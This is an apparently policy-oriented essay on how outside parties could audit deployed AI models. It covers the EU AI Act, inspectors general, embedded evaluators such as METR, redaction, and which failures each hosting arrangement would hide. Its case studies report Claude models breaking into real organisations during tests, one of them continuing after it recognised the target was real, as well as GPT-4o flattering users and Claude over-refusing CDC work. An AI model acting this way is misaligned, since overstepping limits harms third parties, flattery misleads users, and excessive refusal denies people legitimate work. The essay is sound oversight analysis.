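A developer that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, though the developers still choose and pay their auditors.

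Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation, either when the documents it has requested do not show whether the developer complies or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse access.

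The Commission could argue that "technical means" include access to a model's weights and internal activity. Article 92 does not mention desks at the company, interviews with staff or a right to enter the building, so it gives the Commission a stronger right to examine a model than to find out how people in the company use it.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this puts internal tests beyond the Commission's reach, including tests in which agents escaped and broke into other companies' systems. The argument is strongest for a model the developer never releases. Once a model is on the market, the developer has continuing duties to assess and reduce its serious risks, and records of earlier tests may be relevant to those duties. The exemption does not cover "testing in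 real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an unintended escape poorly.

Even without the exemption, Article 92 would not solve the problem of customer-owned hardware. The Commission asks the developer for access, and the developer does not have the logs and settings of a model running on a bank's own servers.

National authorities may be able to get on-site access to high-risk systems, such as those used to assess loan applications. The AI Act gives them the inspection powers of EU product-safety law, including unannounced visits, and makes deployers subject to those powers. The main duties they would enforce do not apply until December 2027.

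### When a government runs the model

An evaluator embedded at Anthropic still cannot see what the US military does with Claude. Someone would have to work inside the military to see that, and several kinds of auditor could do so.

| Who could inspect | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with security clearance | They know how to test AI models | The government decides who gets clearance and what they may see |
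| An agency's inspector general | A legal right to the agency's records | The president can dismiss the inspector |
| A legislature's auditors | They do not answer to the government department they examine | Their access to intelligence work is limited |
| The operator's own testers | They already have access and technical staff | They work for the organisation they check |

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and abuse inside the department and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspector general's investigators could establish facts that no classifier can detect. To check compliance with OpenAI's limit on domestic surveillance, they could trace a set of location records back to the contract under which an agency bought them. To check compliance with the limit on autonomous weapons, they could compare when a model ranked the targets with when an officer approved a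 strike, and then interview the officer.

These powers are limited in the cases that matter most here. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry that needs access to war plans or intelligence if stopping it is necessary for national security, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. An inspector general who can be dismissed this way may hesitate to report that the government broke its promise to a supplier.

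The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the executive branch cannot order it to drop an audit. Some of its staff have security clearances. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. That exception matters for audits of Claude Gov, because intelligence analysis is one of its main uses.

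The military's own testers have the fewest problems with access, but when they test Claude they do not check whether an agency follows its supplier's terms. The Pentagon also has a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who is separate from the offices that buy weapons and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In 2025 the secretary ordered the director's staff cut by about half.

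A mixed team would probably work best. An inspector general or the GAO could supply the legal authority, and a few cleared evaluators the technical knowledge. The public might see only an unclassified summary, but members of Congress with access to the full report could check whether the summary was fair.

Nuclear inspections show that governments will accept outsiders at sensitive sites if the limits are clear. Charnock and colleagues note that states must approve each inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency, that inspectors go to agreed points within declared facilities, and that the state's representatives may accompany them. But prompts are harder to count than declared nuclear material, and someone inspecting an AI system only in agreed rooms could miss a copy of the model in another building.

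### When a private customer runs the model

Banks already host outside inspectors. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to the bank's systems, and US law gives federal examiners access to the banks they supervise. An examiner who already reads loan files could also ask for an AI system's settings, logs and test results. For the financial firm with the investment assistant, the natural inspector would be whichever regulator already examines its trades.

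Many other customers have no such regulator. A developer could write a right of inspection into the contract, but a bank or law firm that refuses to let Anthropic read its prompts is unlikely to let Anthropic's staff into its server room. It would more readily admit an independent auditor whom both sides accept. That auditor could tell the developer whether the classifiers were on and up to date, without revealing what anyone had typed.

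The customer's own internal auditors are the cheapest choice, but they are unlikely to expose misuse that the chief executive ordered.

### Whether an embedded auditor can be independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

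METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the work, but companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it needs for its evaluations and research. An evaluator known for its inside access therefore has something to lose if a company ends that access, even if the company doesn't pay it.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum (2026) with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern. It asks that these evaluators have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. It also calls for several evaluators at each company and encourages them to publish their disagreements.

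One of the forum's conditions is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture has been Anthropic's business partner since 2025 and helps its own clients adopt Claude, which is hard to reconcile with that condition. These business ties look like a bigger conflict than METR's social ties.

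None of these conditions lets an evaluator stay once the host wants it to leave. Only a law or a binding contract can do that. Gyges is therefore right about METR's authority, but goes too far in concluding that METR provides no meaningful check. Without METR, outsiders would not have known about the flaws it found in Anthropic's monitoring or had its less flattering reading of the company's own figures.

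### What the host can hold back

A company can influence an audit by choosing which evidence the auditor sees. Suppose it has 1,000 incident reports and ten of them are damaging. If the company picks 100 for the auditor, it can leave out all ten, whereas an auditor who picks 100 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10). Random selection does not help if someone has already removed the ten from the register, but an auditor on the premises can compare the register with other records, such as support tickets or the rota of engineers called in at night.

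Working on site at OpenAI made it easier for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to ask for evidence. After finding limitations in the first set of transcripts, they asked for a fuller one. They still could not query the model involved, and six days was not long enough for people to read all the material, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

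The host can also limit what the auditor publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and had the right to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

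This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Heavy redaction is therefore not inevitable, although the later assessment dealt with research methods that competitors would especially like to know.

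A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's interpretation without making anything public. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which adds another reader, but one inside the organisation.

In September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for an open security hole, since publication could help attackers, but it mostly protects the company when the finding is that the company ignored its own policy.

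Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make the published results misleading. If 20 companies agreed to audits and the five with serious problems withdrew, the public would see 15 good reports and no bad ones. At a minimum, the evaluator should be free to announce that a company withdrew.

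### Secrets and the shortage of evaluators

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, since an evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model or learn a training method valuable to a rival. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about the most sensitive models, which they discuss under codenames (METR, 2026). Host companies can also require evaluators to work in supervised rooms, use company laptops and wait before joining a competitor. If the wait is long enough, an evaluator could be a smaller risk than an employee who can join a competitor immediately.

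Court-ordered disclosure is harder to guard against. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company might therefore prefer that nobody write down a damaging finding, so an auditor should settle in advance what records to keep.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI and also gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. If the Commission wanted independent experts to examine either company, some of the most experienced candidates would already have worked for it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face hosts AI models and is in early talks with Anthropic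 about an evaluation role.

METR's eleven-week assessment took about 27 person-weeks at one developer. Repeating that effort every quarter at 100 banks, hospitals and government sites would take about 11,000 person-weeks a year, or the full-time work of about 240 people. Most sites would need a much smaller audit, perhaps a few days spent checking the installed software, the logs and the staff's account of how they use the system. Ordinary technology auditors could learn to do much of this work and call in specialists when something looked wrong.

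## Which failures each arrangement would miss

Because there are so few auditors, most failures are discovered by a user, an employee or a victim who happens to notice something odd. How long this takes depends on who can see the evidence, as five recorded failures illustrate.

| Failure | Who noticed | From what | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the software serving Claude, August 2025 | Users | Worse answers | About three weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation |
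| A GPT-4o update that told users what they wanted to hear, April 2025 | OpenAI, partly through its users | Feedback and usage data | Three days |
| An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Users | Public replies | Hours |
| Claude's refusals at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 2025 | Presumably CDC staff | Refused prompts | Unclear |
| Break-ins by Claude models during tests, 2026 | Anthropic | Stored transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

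Nobody has repeated these failures under the other arrangements, so the claims below about how they would have gone there are inferences from who would have held the evidence.

### Faults in the serving software

Three bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 without any change to its weights. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. In late August, a faulty setting began putting stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next word.

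Users complained from early August, but their complaints looked like the usual ones, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It fixed the routing error on 4 September. On 12 September it announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. By Anthropic's dates, the routing error lasted a month and the stray characters lasted just over a week, not the several weeks that Karvonen and colleagues describe.

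Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so they lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. For customers with zero data retention, engineers would have had no stored conversations to read even with permission.

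The routing error also reached Amazon's and Google's clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. At Bedrock's peak rate, a customer sending 50 requests a day would have had one misrouted about every 11 days, which is hardly enough to prompt a complaint. Anthropic published these shares, so it evidently had some way to count misrouted requests on both clouds. A developer could reasonably ask any host for such a count, since it doesn't reveal what customers typed.

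The other two bugs affected neither cloud. A fault in the serving software may exist in only one place, so a developer who tests its own copy may find nothing wrong. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together, and it could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on. If a customer's servers had a bug like this, Anthropic could run the same weights on its own machines and get correct answers.

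File hashes and attestation would not help either, because the weights were correct throughout and the faulty software was the software Anthropic meant to run.

Suppose an isolated site has 200 staff who each send 20 requests a day, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. That makes 32 bad answers a day among 4,000. If the site's routing were "sticky", as Anthropic's was, a conversation that reached the wrong server would tend to stay there, so a few people would get most of the bad answers while their colleagues saw nothing wrong. Even with millions of users, Anthropic needed weeks to take their complaints seriously. The site would have the advantage that its own engineers could read the affected prompts if the security rules allowed.

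A more reliable approach is to run a fixed set of prompts through the live system every day and compare the answers with stored ones. After the incident, Anthropic decided to test its production systems continuously. An isolated site could run such tests without sending anything out.

### A fault in the weights

In April 2025 OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behavior to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behavior.

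The results before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. Although some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

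An auditor with only API access would have had to think of testing for flattery to detect it, while one on the premises could have read the expert testers' comments and asked why the company was overruling them.

This kind of fault is in the weights, so every site that installs them gets it. If a cloud company, a bank and an air-gapped military network had all installed the new GPT-4o, all three would have had the same sycophantic model, and a discovery at any of them would have applied to the others. The military network's users might not have discovered the problem, since they would probably have liked the model too. But its operators could have learned of it from the news, because information can usually enter an air-gapped site much more easily than it can leave.

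The bad version was in use for about five days. If an isolated site installs the newest version once a month, the chance that its delivery day falls within those five days is about one in six. A site that does receive the bad version keeps it for 30 days if nobody sends a warning. Over many such sites, the average exposure is 30 × 1/6 = 5 days, the same as for ChatGPT's users, but about five in six never receive the bad version and the rest run it for a month. A warning would shorten the exposure, because the site's staff could adjust the system prompt while they waited for new weights.

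OpenAI did not announce the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. A customer who installs each version by hand at least knows when the model changed. When the developer runs the service, customers may have to infer this from changes in the model's answers.

### Changed instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the system prompt of the Grok chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of reply when she tried it with a photograph from a dog show. The replies continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation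 of the system prompt*. Nearly two days after the change, xAI explained that the employee had got around its review process.

Golbeck could diagnose the fault from outside because Grok's replies were public. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's made nearly identical points whatever the question, so she concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions. Questioning Grok did not reveal the fault. When CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the claim, it answered no, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

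Golbeck also thought that whoever made the change had botched it, making the topic come up far more often than intended. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, readers would have had much more trouble telling its effects apart from the model's ordinary opinions.

On a private system, fewer people would have seen even a clumsy change. Suppose a manager at the financial firm with the investment assistant adds a line to its prompt telling it to favour the firm's own funds. The advice goes to a few advisers in separate conversations, and it looks like normal investment advice. If the firm runs the assistant on its own servers, the developer cannot see the new line. The evidence is in the firm's record of prompt changes, if it keeps one, and an outsider would have to ask to see it.

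xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The published prompts soon proved incomplete. In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI partly blamed a line in its instructions about not being afraid to offend people. Willison found that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. xAI's investigation blamed an update to "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the chatbot does, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts.

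A published prompt is therefore a claim about which instructions are in use. Attestation could help check it. If each reply came with a signed report containing a hash of all the text the model received as instructions, a reader could compare it with a hash of the published version. The July line would have caused a mismatch. The same check would work on a customer's own servers, subject to the weaknesses of attestation there, but only if the customer agreed to show someone the reports.

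### Refusals

The CDC encountered refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude. An email in the court record describes the problem as "almost resolved", but government lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC had suspected malice or negligence, or had been unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem.

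Excessive refusal is probably the failure most likely to be noticed under any arrangement, because the person who typed the prompt sees the refusal. Sycophancy is easier to miss, because the people best placed to notice it tend to enjoy it.

The developer is less certain to hear about these refusals. The CDC had a reason to report them because it could not change the model itself. Users on a classified network have the same reason but may be unable to share the refused prompts. The developer would then receive a complaint that Claude "won't help with our work" and have to invent similar prompts to find the cause. A customer running an open-weight model might remove the refusals, and the developer would never learn that its safety training had been too strict.

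Refusals can also make the records harder to interpret. An epidemiologist who rewords a refused question about a dangerous virus five times leaves much the same record as someone attempting a jailbreak. On a developer-run service, a reviewer can read the five versions and perhaps tell the difference, but a reviewer who sees only risk scores cannot.

### Break-ins that only the transcripts revealed

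On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest of these runs took place in April.

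The models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and took passwords and several hundred rows of data | Recognised this in all four runs and continued |
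| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems and exposed a security company's credentials | Considered the possibility, then talked itself out of it |
| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the newest model stopped, but warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The models also lacked the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. This is plausible, but an outsider cannot test it on the same runs.

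The discovery depended on having complete records and keeping them long enough. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an auditor who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. If a customer's agent had done the same thing in April under a 30-day retention rule, the transcript would have been deleted by the end of May, and nobody started looking until late July. With zero data retention, only the customer's own logs could have revealed it.

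The victims had evidence too, but at least two of the three had not noticed the break-ins when Anthropic contacted them. The software registry's own security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, which showed that the package was dangerous but not that an AI model had written it.

If the attacks had come from a model on a customer's own internet-connected servers, the developer would have had no transcripts to search. A victim who investigated might have traced the attacks to the customer's network address, but would have needed the customer's help to learn that a model was responsible. Other companies' disclosures could still have prompted the customer to look, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic, but this would have helped only if the customer had kept its logs and was willing to report what it found.

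A model on a properly isolated network could not have reached these victims, which is a strong argument for air gaps. But both companies had believed the test environment was isolated, and neither had checked every route to the internet. An auditor who accepts a contract's "air-gapped" label can make the same mistake. The auditor should have someone try to reach an outside address from the machines that run the model, and inspect the network equipment for connections that this attempt might miss. These checks would not have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers there had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

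The number of incidents also comes from Anthropic's search of its own files. In July the company said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would include access to all the transcripts. Without such a review, an outsider cannot confirm that there were only three incidents.

### Who could notice each failure

The table extends this reasoning to seven types of failure. It assumes that an on-premises model serves only the customer's staff, that the air gap works, and that nobody inside volunteers information or lets an auditor in. Where a cell says "Nobody outside", no outside party would see evidence of the failure itself, and the rest of the cell lists the insiders who could.

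| Failure | Developer-run | Cloud-hosted | On-premises | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or degraded model | Customers and auditors, from its answers | Customers, from its answers; the developer, by comparing them with its own copy's | Nobody outside; staff, from its answers and file hashes | Nobody outside; staff, from its answers and file hashes |
| Disabled or outdated safeguard | Auditors, from prompts it should block | The developer and auditors, from prompts it should block or signed reports | The developer, if the product sends it signed reports; otherwise only administrators, from the settings | Nobody outside; administrators, from the settings |
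| Misuse by a user | The developer, from stored prompts; the customer, from its own logs | The cloud company, from stored prompts; the customer, from its own logs | Nobody outside; security staff, from local logs | Nobody outside; security staff, from local logs |
| Misuse by the operator itself | Nobody outside; the developer's employees, from internal records | Nobody outside; the cloud company's employees, from internal records | Nobody outside; the customer's employees, from prompts and later decisions | Nobody outside; cleared staff, from prompts and later decisions |
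| Slow misuse across sessions | The developer, from linked records; the customer, from alerts or its own logs | The cloud company, from linked records; the customer, from alerts or its own logs | Nobody outside; security staff, from logs that cover the whole period | Nobody outside; security staff, from logs that cover the whole period |
| Harmful behaviour by the model | Auditors, from tests; victims, from their own systems | The developer and auditors, from tests; victims, from their own systems | The developer, from tests of its own copy; victims, from their own systems | The developer, from tests of its own copy; staff, from local logs |
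| Excessive refusals | Customers, from refused prompts | Customers, from refused prompts | Staff, from refused prompts; the developer, from tests of its own copy | Staff, from refused prompts; the developer, from tests of its own copy |

Outsiders cannot send prompts to a model on a customer's own hardware, so they could not notice if it were wrong or degraded. The developer can test its own copy, but that reveals only faults that both copies share. A bank's public chatbot is an exception because clients and auditors can question it even if it runs in the bank's own building. They can therefore check its model and some of its safeguards as they would those of a cloud-hosted system.

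A disabled safeguard on an air-gapped network is hidden for the same reason, and signed reports leave the site only if the operator allows it. On a connected on-premises system, the developer can at least require regular reports and ask questions when the reports stop.

When a user misuses an AI system on the customer's own hardware, only the customer holds the logs that record it. The customer may still notice, since most would want to catch a dishonest employee. Misuse spread over many sessions is harder to catch, and a small site may have no one whose job includes looking for it. If the misuse is an attack on another company, that company may see the damage but not the prompts that led to it.

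Misuse by the operator is the only failure that no outsider could notice under any of the four arrangements, because the operator also holds the records. If a developer's managers used an unreleased model to compile profiles of journalists who criticize the company, customers could test the public service for months and find nothing wrong. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI might come across such a project, but only within the limits the companies set. A cloud company could misuse a developer's model in the same way, and the developer could study only its own copy.

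On a customer's servers or a classified network, the customer's own security staff may be working for the people responsible for the misuse. The journalists would not know either, since people who appear in a prompt are not told. Unless an inspector with legal authority arrives, the misuse will come to light only if an employee sees the prompts, or what the organisation does with the answers, and is willing to report it. On a classified network, that employee also has to find someone with the clearance to hear the report.
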